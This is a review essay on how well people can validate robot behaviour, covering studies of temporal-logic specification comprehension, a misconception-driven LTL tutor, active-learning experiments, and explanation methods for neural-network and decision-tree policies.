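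Vinter (1998) reported the full series of experiments in *Evaluating formal specifications*. According to Siu and colleagues, the trained computer scientists who took part did not always reason logically, and fell back on the shortcuts that people use with natural language. One of these is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the same terms as the rule. For example, someone checking the rule "if the alarm sounds, the arm is still" will naturally look at alarms and at still arms, because the rule mentions both. They are more likely to overlook a moving arm, although the rule is broken only when the arm moves while the alarm is sounding.

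Participants also made errors when a specification referred to familiar things in the real world, because they drew on what they knew about those things instead of what the specification stated. This could be a serious problem for household robots, whose rules will be about doors, stairs and children.

In Vinter's experiments, the number of years a person had worked with formal methods was the best predictor of their accuracy, ahead of the type of training they had received. Short courses helped people read the notation, but not interpret it correctly. This suggests that a certificate from a two-day course would be weak evidence that someone can validate specifications. Experience may not produce the skill, however, since people who are good at this kind of reasoning may be more likely to stay in the field. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter also used the results to build a tentative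 model to predict how likely a piece of specification is to mislead its readers.

A later study was more optimistic. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students who were in the last third of a university course on Z. In the first of two online questionnaires, the students saw a small specification with some input data and chose the result from a list, with no time pressure. Their accuracy depended on what the question required:

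| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Understanding mathematical symbols | 89% |
| Interpreting implications ("if A, then B") | 79% |
| A single implication | 83% |
| An implication inside another implication | 66% |
| Interpreting incomplete operations | 63% |

The students had particular trouble with incomplete operations, which describe only part of what happens when the system changes state. In most programming languages, a variable keeps its value if an instruction doesn't mention it, but in Z its new value is left open. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs, and advise specification writers always to describe what an operation does in every situation. Robot specifications can mislead readers in a similar way, because they allow whatever they don't forbid. The faulty rule for the grid robot had no distance requirement after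 step 20, so a reader who assumed that the robot would keep behaving as before would have missed the danger.

According to Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, found that the number of defects in a specification rose with the number of logical implications. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's own students understood implications well unless one was nested inside another. The two researchers concluded that the earlier findings do not necessarily hold and that about two months of modest training is enough to understand a specification.

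That conclusion seems generous for anything that affects safety. Students in the middle of a course on the subject got about one answer in six wrong, even with a single implication. If a specification contained five implications and a reader had an independent 83% chance of understanding each, they would understand all five only 39% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a longer document gives readers more chances to misunderstand something. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer may be right that training makes specifications readable, but implications may still be a source of risk, as Vinter's group argues.

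Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). In part of that study of misconceptions, students and researchers familiar with LTL judged whether particular traces satisfied particular formulas. They did better than the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they too found mismatches harder to recognise than matches.

The scores from these studies are not directly comparable because the languages, participants, answer options and tasks all differed. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students worked out one result from one set of data, and Greenman and colleagues' participants checked one trace at a time. Only participants in the 2023 experiment were asked to consider every trajectory that a specification allows.

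### How far the 2023 result extends

Siu and colleagues don't claim that people would be 45% accurate with a real robot. They acknowledge several differences between their experiment and practical validation, some of which could make accuracy higher in practice and others lower.

The scores probably understate what people could achieve, because the task was new to everybody and a few practice questions are no substitute for a month of doing the job. In Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's study, students took a median of 34 seconds over the first version of one specification and 14.5 seconds over the third, which gives some idea of how quickly practice can have an effect. This shows only that they got faster at a problem they had already seen, and the study found no significant link between speed and accuracy.

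The objection applies even more to the experts. There were only 13, and people who work in formal methods rarely validate specifications by hand. They tend to use specifications to learn about a system's properties, many of which software can prove for them. The result therefore can't show how well specialists in manual validation would do, if any exist. Siu and colleagues suspect that practice in finding ways to break rules matters more than practice in writing them, so they suggest looking at how auditors and lawyers train.

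The game was also abstract, and participants knew only what the instructions told them about the robot. A farmer who reprogrammes a harvester knows the field, the machine and what has gone wrong before, which might help the farmer imagine failures that a stranger would miss. But Vinter's findings suggest that familiarity with a subject could also lead people to read their own assumptions into the formula. A real specification would also be much longer, which is unlikely to make it easier to judge.

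Finally, participants who approved a bad specification missed out on only the 67 cents they would have earned for the right answer. A validator who made a real mistake could lose their job or injure someone. Siu and colleagues cite research showing that people respond more strongly to losses than to gains, and suggest an experiment built around losses. Fear of a penalty would probably reduce the affirmation bias by making people reject more specifications. But they might reject more good specifications as well as bad ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

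These objections weaken any prediction about how people would perform in practice, but they do much less to support the claim the experiment tested, that formal specifications are inherently interpretable. If that were true, motivated adults should have been able to judge a paragraph of rules about a game with stationary opponents, especially after someone had translated the rules into English. An exact meaning is not enough to make a specification easy to validate.

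The experiment doesn't show whether formal specifications work better or worse than the alternatives, because no group judged the same robot by watching it play or by reading an ordinary description of its strategy. People might score below 45% without a specification, and Siu told MIT News that the team doesn't think anyone should give up on using specifications to explain robots. The paper suggests asking users to choose the valid specification from several, showing example runs next to the rules, and rewriting the rules in equivalent forms that are easier to follow.

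No one appears to have published a direct replication or rebuttal in 2025 or 2026, but a few newer experiments touch on the same questions. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) tested whether software could work out a formal specification from 35 people's examples of how to arrange objects. It measured participants' responses to arrangements that followed the specification, so they could judge the result without reading the logic.

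Some evidence favours formal logic more directly. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) evaluated ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people ask about an AI agent's behaviour by building queries in a version of LTL for finite traces. The researchers concluded that the participants, who had no training in logic, could express behaviour as formal queries and understand the output accurately. Validation is harder, because a query covers one kind of behaviour, while a validator has to consider every behaviour that the rules permit.

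Even so, some participants found the tool hard to understand at first, and two kinds of mistake stood out. Some people confused the positions of cars, such as whether the agent was behind or in front of another car. Others did not understand constraints on what happened during a trace, and usually ignored them. In one question, every answer fitted the start and end of the trace, so participants needed the constraint on what happened in between to identify the correct one. A validator who ignored such constraints would check that a robot starts in the right place and reaches its goal, but overlook what it is allowed to do on the way.

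## Can people be taught to validate formal specifications?

Teaching helps people read temporal logic, but there is much less evidence that it helps them validate specifications. The ASQ-IT users who ignored what happened in the middle of a trace had misread a constraint, which is the sort of mistake a teacher can correct. But a validator can read every clause correctly and still approve a dangerous rule, because the danger may lie in something no clause forbids.

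### The skills a validator needs

Validating a specification takes at least five skills:

1. knowing what the logical operators mean
2. judging whether one trajectory satisfies the formula
3. reasoning about all the trajectories that the formula allows
4. searching for a counterexample
5. noticing that a requirement is missing

The faulty rule for the grid robot, F[0,30](at goal) ∧ G[0,20](distance to opponent > 1), drops the distance requirement ten steps too early. If shown the trajectory in which the robot comes too close at step 25, anyone who knows the operators can confirm that it obeys the rule. In practice, validators have to find that trajectory themselves.

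A validator can cover every trajectory with a few lines of reasoning by starting from the ways the robot could fail, which are arriving late and getting caught. The F clause rules out arriving late, and the G clause rules out getting caught at steps 0 to 20, so the remaining risk is getting caught at steps 21 to 30. The validator then checks the map for a square next to an opponent where the robot could be at step 21 or later and still reach the goal by step 30. Such a square must be within nine moves of the goal. If the robot can get to one without coming too close to an opponent earlier, the rule is invalid. If there is no such square, the rule is safe on this map, assuming the run ends when the robot arrives.

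But this search can find only the failures that someone has thought to list. If the user would also object to the robot crossing a flower bed, but neither the rule nor the user has mentioned flower beds, comparing the rule with the stated intent won't reveal the problem. Hurley and colleagues gave their participants the complete conditions for winning, so their experiment didn't fully test the ability to think of unstated failures.

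### Reading and writing temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

The study covered four groups over two years. In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions and answered one another's, using software that favoured questions people disagreed on. In 2021, 57 students and 29 researchers took written surveys built from the most revealing questions. In 2022, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered, which helped to distinguish misconceptions from slips of attention.

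LTL normally describes runs that never end, but most robot tasks do end. A variant called LTLf describes finite runs, and the difference can confuse people. The operator X means "in the next state". On an endless run, G(X red) means that a light is red in every state after the first. Under LTLf, no run can satisfy the same formula because the last state has no next state, so a robot given this rule would have no permissible plan.

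For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 answers about the two logics. Their participants included students in Britain and the United States, and researchers connected with a symposium on LTLf. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in both studies. For the 2021 and 2022 groups, the single-trace percentages are the number of errors the researchers list divided by the number of answers.

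| Group | Logic | Judging one trace | Putting a formula into English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | LTL | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | LTL | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | LTL | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 22 British students, 2023 | LTLf | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | LTLf | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
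| 31 US engineering students, textbook only | LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | LTL | 20% | 39% | 63% |

In every row, people made the fewest errors when judging one trace and the most when writing a formula. This is mildly encouraging, because validators spend more time reading than writing. But these formulas were short, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that complicated ones have many other problems. Owners who reprogramme a robot may also have to write rules, and even the researchers made mistakes in more than a quarter of theirs.

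The rows are harder to compare with one another because the questions and teaching differed. The British students had lectures on both logics and did the tests as homework. In 2023 they also answered 92% of questions on ordinary LTL correctly, so a short course can teach the basics well. However, they had chosen an optional course on software agents that relies heavily on this logic.

The American students were learning LTL for a course on embedded systems, which left little time for it. They took their first test after reading the textbook and the second after a lecture. Their error rates fell only a little, but the second test was harder. Seven fewer students took it, and if the weaker ones dropped out, that would account for some of the improvement.

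The symposium respondents made more mistakes than the British students, even though the event attracted leading researchers. Only eleven of them claimed to know LTLf. The respondents had no lesson on it beforehand, and the organisers gave them 15 minutes at the event, though more than half finished later. General expertise in logic may not carry over to an unfamiliar variant without some teaching.

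### Common misconceptions

When writing LTL, people most often left out "always" (G). An engineer might write "distance to opponent > 1" and assume it applies throughout the run. Without G, LTL applies it only to the first state, so the robot could start at a safe distance and then drive into an opponent.

Many people also misread the operator U, "until". The formula x U y requires x to hold until y does, and it also requires y to happen eventually. Half the students in the 2021 class overlooked the second condition when translating formulas into English, as did nine of the 11 students in 2022. They would therefore be surprised that a robot waiting for ever at a locked door violates the rule "wait U door open".

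Some people read "and" as "and then". In LTL, "grip ∧ lift" requires the robot to grip and lift in the same state. If the robot should grip first and lift in the next state, the engineer has to write "grip ∧ X lift".

One exercise asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. Some participants wrote:

F(red ∧ X(G ¬red))

In English, there is some state in which the light is red and after which it is never red again. This sounds right, but consider a light that goes on, off, on, and then stays off. In the third state, the light is red and never comes on again, so the formula is true, although the light has been on twice. The formula describes the last time the light is on and puts no limit on earlier times. A correct version is:

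(¬red) U (red ∧ X(G ¬red))

Now the light has to stay off until the one state in which it is red. The people who made this mistake seem to have assumed that F refers to the first red state, but any suitable red state satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues found this assumption among twelve students in 2021, three in 2022 and two formal methods researchers, and in a published robotics paper.

Testing doesn't always expose such mistakes. If an engineer misunderstands "exactly once" and bases both the formula and the robot on that misunderstanding, the robot will pass a check against the formula. Greenman and colleagues point out that software tools in general can't produce a counterexample when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

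### The LTL Tutor

The researchers have since used their list of misconceptions to build an online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tutor is designed to identify why a learner got a question wrong.

It starts by generating a random formula and translating it into English. For example, G(engine ⇒ F headlight) becomes a sentence meaning that whenever the engine is running, the headlight must be on at that moment or later. It then creates wrong answers by changing the formula in ways that match known misconceptions. Deleting the G gives engine ⇒ F headlight, which applies only at the start. A learner who chooses this answer has probably assumed an "always" that isn't there. Deleting the F gives a formula that requires the headlight to be on whenever the engine is running. A random change, such as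 replacing ⇒ with ∧, would also produce a wrong answer, but few learners would choose it, and a teacher would learn little from those who did.

The tutor also asks learners whether a trace satisfies a formula, or which of several traces does. When they make a mistake, they see an example or an explanation specific to that question. They can step through a trace and see which parts of the formula are true at each point.

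Because a single wrong answer could be a slip, the tutor keeps a running estimate of how likely each misconception is and gives recent mistakes more weight. It then generates more formulas with the operators the learner finds difficult. After five wrong answers, it describes the learner's most likely misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives an example.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. Of the wrong answers, 29% were consistent with the missing-"always" mistake, 24% came from reading a formula as stronger than it is, and 19% came from confusing operators such as "always" and "eventually". These figures measure how much people used the tutor and which mistakes they made, not whether anyone improved.

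Many users seem never to have received the general explanation. At an error rate of 23%, a learner would need about 21 questions to make five mistakes, but the average user answered only nine. Students whose instructors assigned the tutor as coursework may have answered far more. Some errors may also have come from the tutor's English, which includes sentences such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this phrasing is confusing.

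The tutor covers knowing the operators, judging single traces and matching a formula to an English sentence. That sentence is correct by definition, so learners never have to ask whether it is what a user needs.

### Does producing examples help?

In 2024, Hurley and colleagues tried to teach the later skills with active learning, in which students carry out a task and think about what they are doing. There was good reason to expect this to work, since a 2014 analysis of 225 studies, which they cite, found that active learning improved results and reduced failure rates in science, engineering and mathematics courses. As far as they knew, no one had applied research on human learning to the validation of formal specifications before.

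The researchers recruited 55 adults. Four thought aloud as they worked, and their results were analysed separately. The other 51 were split into three groups. The control group only judged whether each specification was valid. Before answering, the second group had to draw example trajectories, which were supposed to obey the specification. They needed three winning trajectories to call a specification valid, or one losing trajectory to call it invalid. The third group did the same but got immediate feedback from a runtime monitor, which rejected any trajectory that broke the specification.

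After an introduction with videos, a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged ten specifications. These used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols, and gave positions as grid coordinates. The researchers avoided phrases such as "distance from hostile", which would have made the task too easy. Participants therefore had to work out which squares a rule allowed and compare them with the opponents' positions.

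| Group | People analysed | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62 ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, no feedback | 15 | 66 ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, with feedback | 15 | 67 ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing trajectories roughly doubled the time spent on the task without a detectable gain in accuracy. The researchers consider accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

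The published statistics for this comparison contain a mistake. Both the NeurIPS conference paper and Hurley and colleagues' earlier preprint give F(2, 42) = 0.0804 and p = 0.453. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and an F of 0.0804 would give a p of about 0.92. A p of 0.453 would need an F of about 0.80, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point. The 42 also implies 45 participants, but the published counts leave 43. Recalculating from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes in the table gives an F of about 0.4 and a p of about 0.66. None of these p-values is near the usual threshold of 0.05, so the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion.

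The small groups are a bigger problem. With about 15 people in each and a standard deviation of about 15 points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference was roughly 16 points. It would probably have missed an improvement in accuracy from 62% to 72%. The five-point gap between the control group and the group with feedback is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. One session is therefore unlikely to have a very large benefit, but it could still have a useful one.

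The researchers also excluded eight people who had given up, judging mainly by how quickly they answered. Four were in the control group and one was in the group with feedback. If feedback kept people working who would otherwise have given up, comparing only those who remained would hide part of its benefit. The scoring may also have slightly lowered the feedback group's results. Participants who repeatedly failed to draw an acceptable trajectory could give up on a question and guess, and the researchers marked the guess wrong even if it was right. This happened on eight of the group's 160 questions, so it can have lowered the group's score by only a few points.

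Finally, the training lasted one session. Much of the research showing strong effects from active learning followed students for a semester or longer. Hurley and colleagues recommend studies with several sessions.

### Why good examples accompanied wrong answers

In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored part of the rule, and others were too short to be meaningful. So even the second skill, judging one trajectory, was unreliable among people who had just had a tutorial. Participants with feedback also made mistakes, but they found out about them when the monitor rejected their trajectories, which it did for 108 of 506.

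Drawing trajectories correctly didn't always go with judging the rule correctly. People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that obeyed the rule when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid.

This result follows largely from what each answer required. To call an invalid rule valid, a participant had to draw three winning trajectories that obeyed it, which is often easy. Under the faulty grid rule, any three routes that reach the goal in time and stay well away from opponents are enough, and none of them reveals the danger at step 25. To reject the rule properly, a participant had to find a losing trajectory that obeyed it, which is harder. Some participants evidently drew a losing trajectory that broke the rule, so their answer was right but their example did not support it.

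No losing trajectory obeys a valid rule, so anyone who wrongly rejected a valid rule and drew a losing trajectory must have drawn one that breaks the rule. A monitor can catch that mistake, but not the more dangerous one of approving an invalid rule because of three good examples.

The exercise may therefore have trained the wrong skill. Participants had to produce a losing trajectory only if they already wanted to answer "invalid", so those who leaned towards "valid" could spend their time on examples that supported that answer. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing trajectories made people focus on a small part of what the rule allowed. Requiring everyone to try to defeat the robot before approving its rule would test more directly whether people can learn to search for counterexamples.

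One participant worked out this approach without being told: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get tagged, the participant then checked whether it might fail to reach the goal within 30 steps. This is almost the same search as in the worked example, with safety checked before liveness. Six participants mentioned both kinds of requirement in their comments. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases that violate these requirements, but they did not test this training.

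In other comments, seven participants found the presentation or syntax of the rules confusing, and four of them mentioned nested operators. The hardest question, with only 32% correct, contained a "not". But other questions with a "not" had ordinary scores, and the length and nesting of a rule did not predict accuracy.

The experiment also didn't teach people to recognise when they were wrong. In all three groups, participants were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Participants with more experience of science and engineering were more confident in general, and experience was more strongly linked to confidence in wrong answers than in right ones.

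The 65% average from 2024 isn't comparable to the 45% that Siu and colleagues found in 2023. Participants in 2024 chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing alone would have scored higher. The 2024 rules were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and the game and tutorials were different. The 2024 participants showed no significant affirmation bias. The new task may have reduced the bias, or the experiment, which was smaller and had ten questions per person, may have failed to detect it.

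### Tools that make the task easier

If training has only a limited effect, designers can change the task instead, for example by providing a tool that generates examples or explanations. A computer can test whether the tool's output is correct, but only an experiment with people can show whether the tool helps them judge rules better.

Researchers have tested some of these aids. In a 2023 study, translating formulas into English or decision trees made no detectable difference to accuracy. The runtime monitor tested in 2024 didn't either, but it may have made the work less frustrating. Of the 14 participants who expressed confusion or frustration, eight had drawn trajectories without feedback and one had drawn them with feedback.

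Changing a single word in a specification language can help. Electrum, a version of LTL that uses English words, had an operator called "after", meaning "in the next state". Students used it to join two clauses, as they would in English, and the software accepted their formulas but gave them a meaning other than the one they intended. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for a later class, and their data suggest the new name worked better. The group that maintains Alloy, a related language, also agreed to change the language's rules so that the software would report such formulas as errors.

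Graphical editors let people see what a formula means as they write it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving situations from an international standard into STL, describes one such editor, *STL Debugger*. An engineer types a formula in one pane, and the other shows its meaning and examples as plots or animations. If an example isn't what the engineer intended, they revise the formula. The researchers found the tool useful for their own formulas even though they already had a background in logic. Their experience doesn't show whether it would help a farmer or a safety inspector validate a rule more accurately.

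Templates can save people from writing logic from scratch. An engineer might choose "whenever A happens, B eventually follows" and fill in A and B, and the software writes the formula G(A ⇒ F B). Greenman and colleagues mention a collection of such patterns for robot missions, drawn from hundreds of natural-language descriptions. Templates prevent some notation errors, but an engineer can still choose the wrong template.

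A hierarchical specification breaks a long formula into named parts. For the grid robot, the top level might be "arrive in time and stay clear", with a separate definition for each phrase. A validator can check one definition at a time and see where each requirement belongs. This should appeal to the participants who struggled with nesting, although nesting did not predict accuracy in either experiment. But if the definition of "stay clear" covers only steps 0 to 20, a validator who trusts the name may miss that limit. Vinter's trained readers made a similar mistake when they relied on their knowledge of familiar things instead of the specification.

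Other tools explain why a trajectory breaks a rule by showing the smallest part that proves the violation. If the robot has to keep its distance throughout, one step at which it comes too close is enough. If the robot has to reach the goal at some point from step 0 to step 30, the explanation needs all 31 steps, because any one of them could have satisfied the rule. Such explanations could help with the mistakes that people made when drawing trajectories. In the 2024 survey on finite traces, respondents who had to explain a mismatch themselves were wrong 4% to 22% of the time, depending on the group. But these explanations only cover trajectories that break the written rule, and a validator should worry about unwanted trajectories that obey it.

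Hurley and colleagues propose that software should look for worrying trajectories. STL makes this possible because it can measure the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a rule. If the rule is that the distance must exceed 1 from step 0 to step 20, the score is the smallest distance during those steps, minus 1. A robot whose closest distance is two squares scores 1, and one whose closest distance is five squares scores 4. Trajectories that only just satisfy the rule may be the edge cases a person should examine.

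This would help if the threshold were wrong, but not necessarily if a requirement were missing. The faulty grid rule doesn't measure distance after step 20. A robot could stay five squares away until then and still get caught at step 25, but its trajectory would score 4 on the distance requirement and the software would rank it among the safest.

Another approach is to show the user a trajectory that one candidate rule allows and another forbids. Suppose an engineer isn't sure whether the distance requirement should end at step 20 or step 30. Software can find a trajectory that only the shorter requirement allows, such as the one that passes an opponent at step 25. If the user says this behaviour would be unacceptable, the software discards the shorter requirement. If each question eliminates half of the remaining candidates, three questions are enough to choose among eight.

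The user never has to read the logic or search through thousands of trajectories. They only have to judge one trajectory at a time against what they want. This is easier than judging a trajectory against a formula, which was itself the task on which people made the fewest errors in both of Greenman and colleagues' studies. Those results make the approach promising, but the studies didn't test people choosing rules for a robot. The method also depends on having a good set of candidate rules. If none of them mentions flower beds, the software may never show the user a robot driving through one.

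## How well can people judge a robot run by a neural network?

A neural network has no clauses for a validator to read, so researchers usually measure how well people understand one by asking them to predict what the robot will do in a new situation. They first show people the robot's behaviour, often with an explanation. They can then run the policy to check whether each prediction is right.

### Predicting a policy and approving it

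Someone who predicts a robot correctly may still judge poorly whether its behaviour is acceptable. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead to judge an explanation by whether it helps a developer repair a faulty agent. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.) The researchers plan to use a language model as the developer and have no results yet. One of their planned faults shows the problem with relying on prediction.

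In their example, an agent moves around a grid where a large treasure is worth 10 points, a small one 1 and a pit −5. Reward clipping, a common shortcut in training, gives the agent the same reward for either treasure. The agent would then presumably head for whichever was nearer. An observer who didn't know that a large treasure was worth ten small ones could soon predict every move and see nothing wrong.

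A person can also reject a robot's policy without being able to predict what the robot will do next, for example after seeing it knock over a child. Validators need to predict a robot's behavior mainly to approve it, because approval depends on how it will behave in situations nobody has watched.

Developers sometimes ask people directly whether a robot did well. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of checking robot policies. In some, people choose the better of two trajectories, or draw a curve over a video to score the robot's progress from 0 to 1. In others, people watch the robot work and take over when it is about to make a mistake.

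People also judge videos that a computer model generates in place of real runs. They have to decide whether the robot succeeds in the video and whether the real robot would have done the same. If the video shows a success where the real robot would have failed, the policy looks better than it is.

Wan and colleagues consider a person's verdict the closest available measure of what a task is meant to achieve, though people can be subjective or inconsistent. Human verdicts are also expensive, so developers use them to train cheaper automatic judges. But a test that treats the human verdict as the correct answer can't measure how often the human is wrong. Prediction tests have an independent correct answer, although they address a narrower question.

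### Explanations as trees, text and programs

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) used differentiable decision trees, which are neural networks whose calculations follow the shape of a decision tree, so engineers can convert them into ordinary decision trees after training. The researchers tested four ways of explaining such a policy on 231 people, using a simulated car on a motorway.

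Participants first watched the car drive for a minute. They then saw four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next actions by choosing from five options, including "none of the above". After that, they did the same task with an explanation, which was a decision tree, a text description, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a program of "if" and "else" statements. The tree represented the car's policy exactly.

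People predicted best with the tree. The researchers' statistical model estimated that using the tree instead of either text version added 1.1 to 1.3 correct answers out of four. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. People's preferences were also a poor guide to what helped them in the 2023 experiment on specifications.

The best format also depended on the reader. People with little experience of computer science predicted the robot's behavior better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. Some participants found the program so confusing that it put them off, and one said it made them doubt an answer they had already chosen. A manufacturer that tested its explanations only on engineers might choose a format that made its customers worse at predicting what the robot will do.

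One good demonstration may make people like a robot more without helping them to understand it. Some participants watched an introductory video in which the car reached the finish line, and others watched one in which it crashed, although the same policy was driving in both. Those who saw it succeed reported a more favourable attitude afterwards, but the researchers found no effect on their predictions.

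Trees helped here but format made no detectable difference in the specification experiment, and the difference in tasks may explain why. A reader can predict one action from a tree by answering a few questions and following one branch, but to validate the whole tree they would have to follow every branch and decide whether the user would accept the result.

### Working from a tree and from a network

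A few experiments have asked the same people to work from both a decision tree and a neural network. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), 34 people received driving controllers in three forms: a tree, a paragraph of text and a network with its weights. They gave six answers for each form, working out the car's acceleration and lane change from three sets of inputs.

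People were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and much quicker with the tree or the paragraph than with the network. Results for the tree and the paragraph didn't differ significantly. People didn't improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on the first set of inputs, perhaps because they later became tired or because that set was easier. A picture of the traffic didn't make the controllers significantly easier to interpret.

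*Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which 20 university students were quicker and more often correct with decision trees than with neural networks. For *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), researchers asked 15 people to trace controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart, after simplifying the network's weights to make the arithmetic less frustrating.

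These tests mostly measure whether people can carry out a calculation that a computer could do instantly. They don't show whether people can tell a good controller from a bad one. In the driving research, one tree had only 33 parameters but made 30 unsafe lane changes in ten test runs on a simulated motorway, more than any of the three networks tested. Another tree, with 49 parameters, made none. A person could calculate every output of the 33-parameter tree correctly and still not realise how badly it drove.

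Engineers may also show people a decision tree that doesn't match the network. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens with differentiable decision trees. Each question in the network can combine all the inputs, but the usual conversion keeps only the input with the largest weight and replaces a gradual preference between branches with a strict yes or no.

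Suppose the network favours braking when 0.6 × closeness + 0.5 × speed is greater than 0.7, where closeness to the car ahead and speed both run from 0 to 1. At full speed and a closeness of 0.5, the total is 0.8, so it favours braking. The converted tree leaves out speed and checks only whether 0.6 × closeness is greater than 0.7. Since that product cannot exceed 0.6, this part of the tree never leads to braking. A validator who read the tree would be judging a different controller from the one in the car. Paleja and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training the controller as a readable tree from the start, so people inspect the same tree that drives the car.

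### Selected demonstrations and summaries

Most people would find watching a robot more natural than tracing a tree, but much of what a robot does is uneventful. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects short clips of the moments it calculates to be most important in the policy's behavior. A validator who watches only these clips may miss a fault that occurs elsewhere.

*ASQ-IT* (2023) compares HIGHLIGHTS with the query tool described earlier, which lets people ask to see particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers created faulty driving agents by combining two trained agents. One drove until a trigger event, such as being in the second lane below another car, and then the other took over. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the faults, eight with ASQ-IT and five with HIGHLIGHTS.

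According to Rachum and colleagues, interactive queries helped people identify faulty behaviour. With so few participants, this is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect the result. Users still have to suspect a problem themselves, such as the agent changing its behaviour near other cars, but they can then ask for more examples of that situation, which a fixed set of clips might not include.

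Rachum and colleagues also report on a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, who trained an agent to play the arcade game Space Invaders without letting it see its own ship. The proportion of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they looked at counterfactual states, which are altered versions of a game scene in which the agent would have acted differently. Altered scenes can reveal what a network ignores, which is hard to learn from ordinary play because an agent may play well for some time despite the flaw.

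This shows that people can find a fault in a network without reading its weights, at least when the fault is large and the explanation suits it. Counterfactual states may not reveal other kinds of fault, such as when a warehouse robot detects everything relevant but makes the wrong trade-off between speed and safety.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced a network's decision, usually by colouring the pixels of an image. If a delivery robot stops at a kerb, the map might highlight a cyclist.

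*Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tested saliency maps on an image classifier instead of a robot. The network sorted handwritten Japanese characters into two types and was right 85% of the time. Participants were told only that the characters were "moon" and "sun" symbols, and had to predict which type the network would choose for each of twelve images. The network was wrong on six of the twelve, so a person who recognised every symbol would have predicted only six of its choices correctly.

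Across three experiments, 488 people took part fully or partially. They made predictions once without an explanation, then five more times after seeing one. The software chose a saliency map for the kind of image some people had predicted worst, and gave others a map chosen at random. Predictions improved at first in both groups, but people with targeted maps did no better than those with random ones.

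Targeting seemed to work better with prototypes, which are typical examples of how the network classifies images, and with a mixture of prototypes and maps, but the results varied widely between people. The experiment had no group that went without explanations throughout, so some of the early improvement may have come from practice. Such a group matters because explanations sometimes add nothing. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mills and colleagues in which a language model made the predictions instead of people, and no method of explanation did better than giving no explanation.

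A saliency map covers only one of the many decisions a robot makes in a run. It also shows what influenced the network, but not whether that influence was good. For example, a map might highlight the same pedestrian both before the robot brakes and before it accelerates.

### Teaching people a policy

If explanations alone have mixed effects, people may need lessons. Researchers have developed a teaching loop in which learners watch demonstrations of a robot, predict its route in a new setting, and see the correct route beside their own if they were wrong. The loop repeats until it has covered every trade-off that guides the robot.

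In a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) reports that Lee and colleagues had improved people's predictions by adding feedback and gradually increasing the difficulty, but that people still struggled with complex policies. Narayan tried two techniques from school teaching: asking learners to explain their reasoning and showing them wrong answers to correct.

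Participants learned the policies of two robots on small grids. One robot was a taxi that had to collect and deliver a package. It lost one point for every action, lost extra points in mud, and earned a reward at recharge stations. Narayan disguised the mud and the stations as coloured shapes so that learners couldn't rely on what they already knew.

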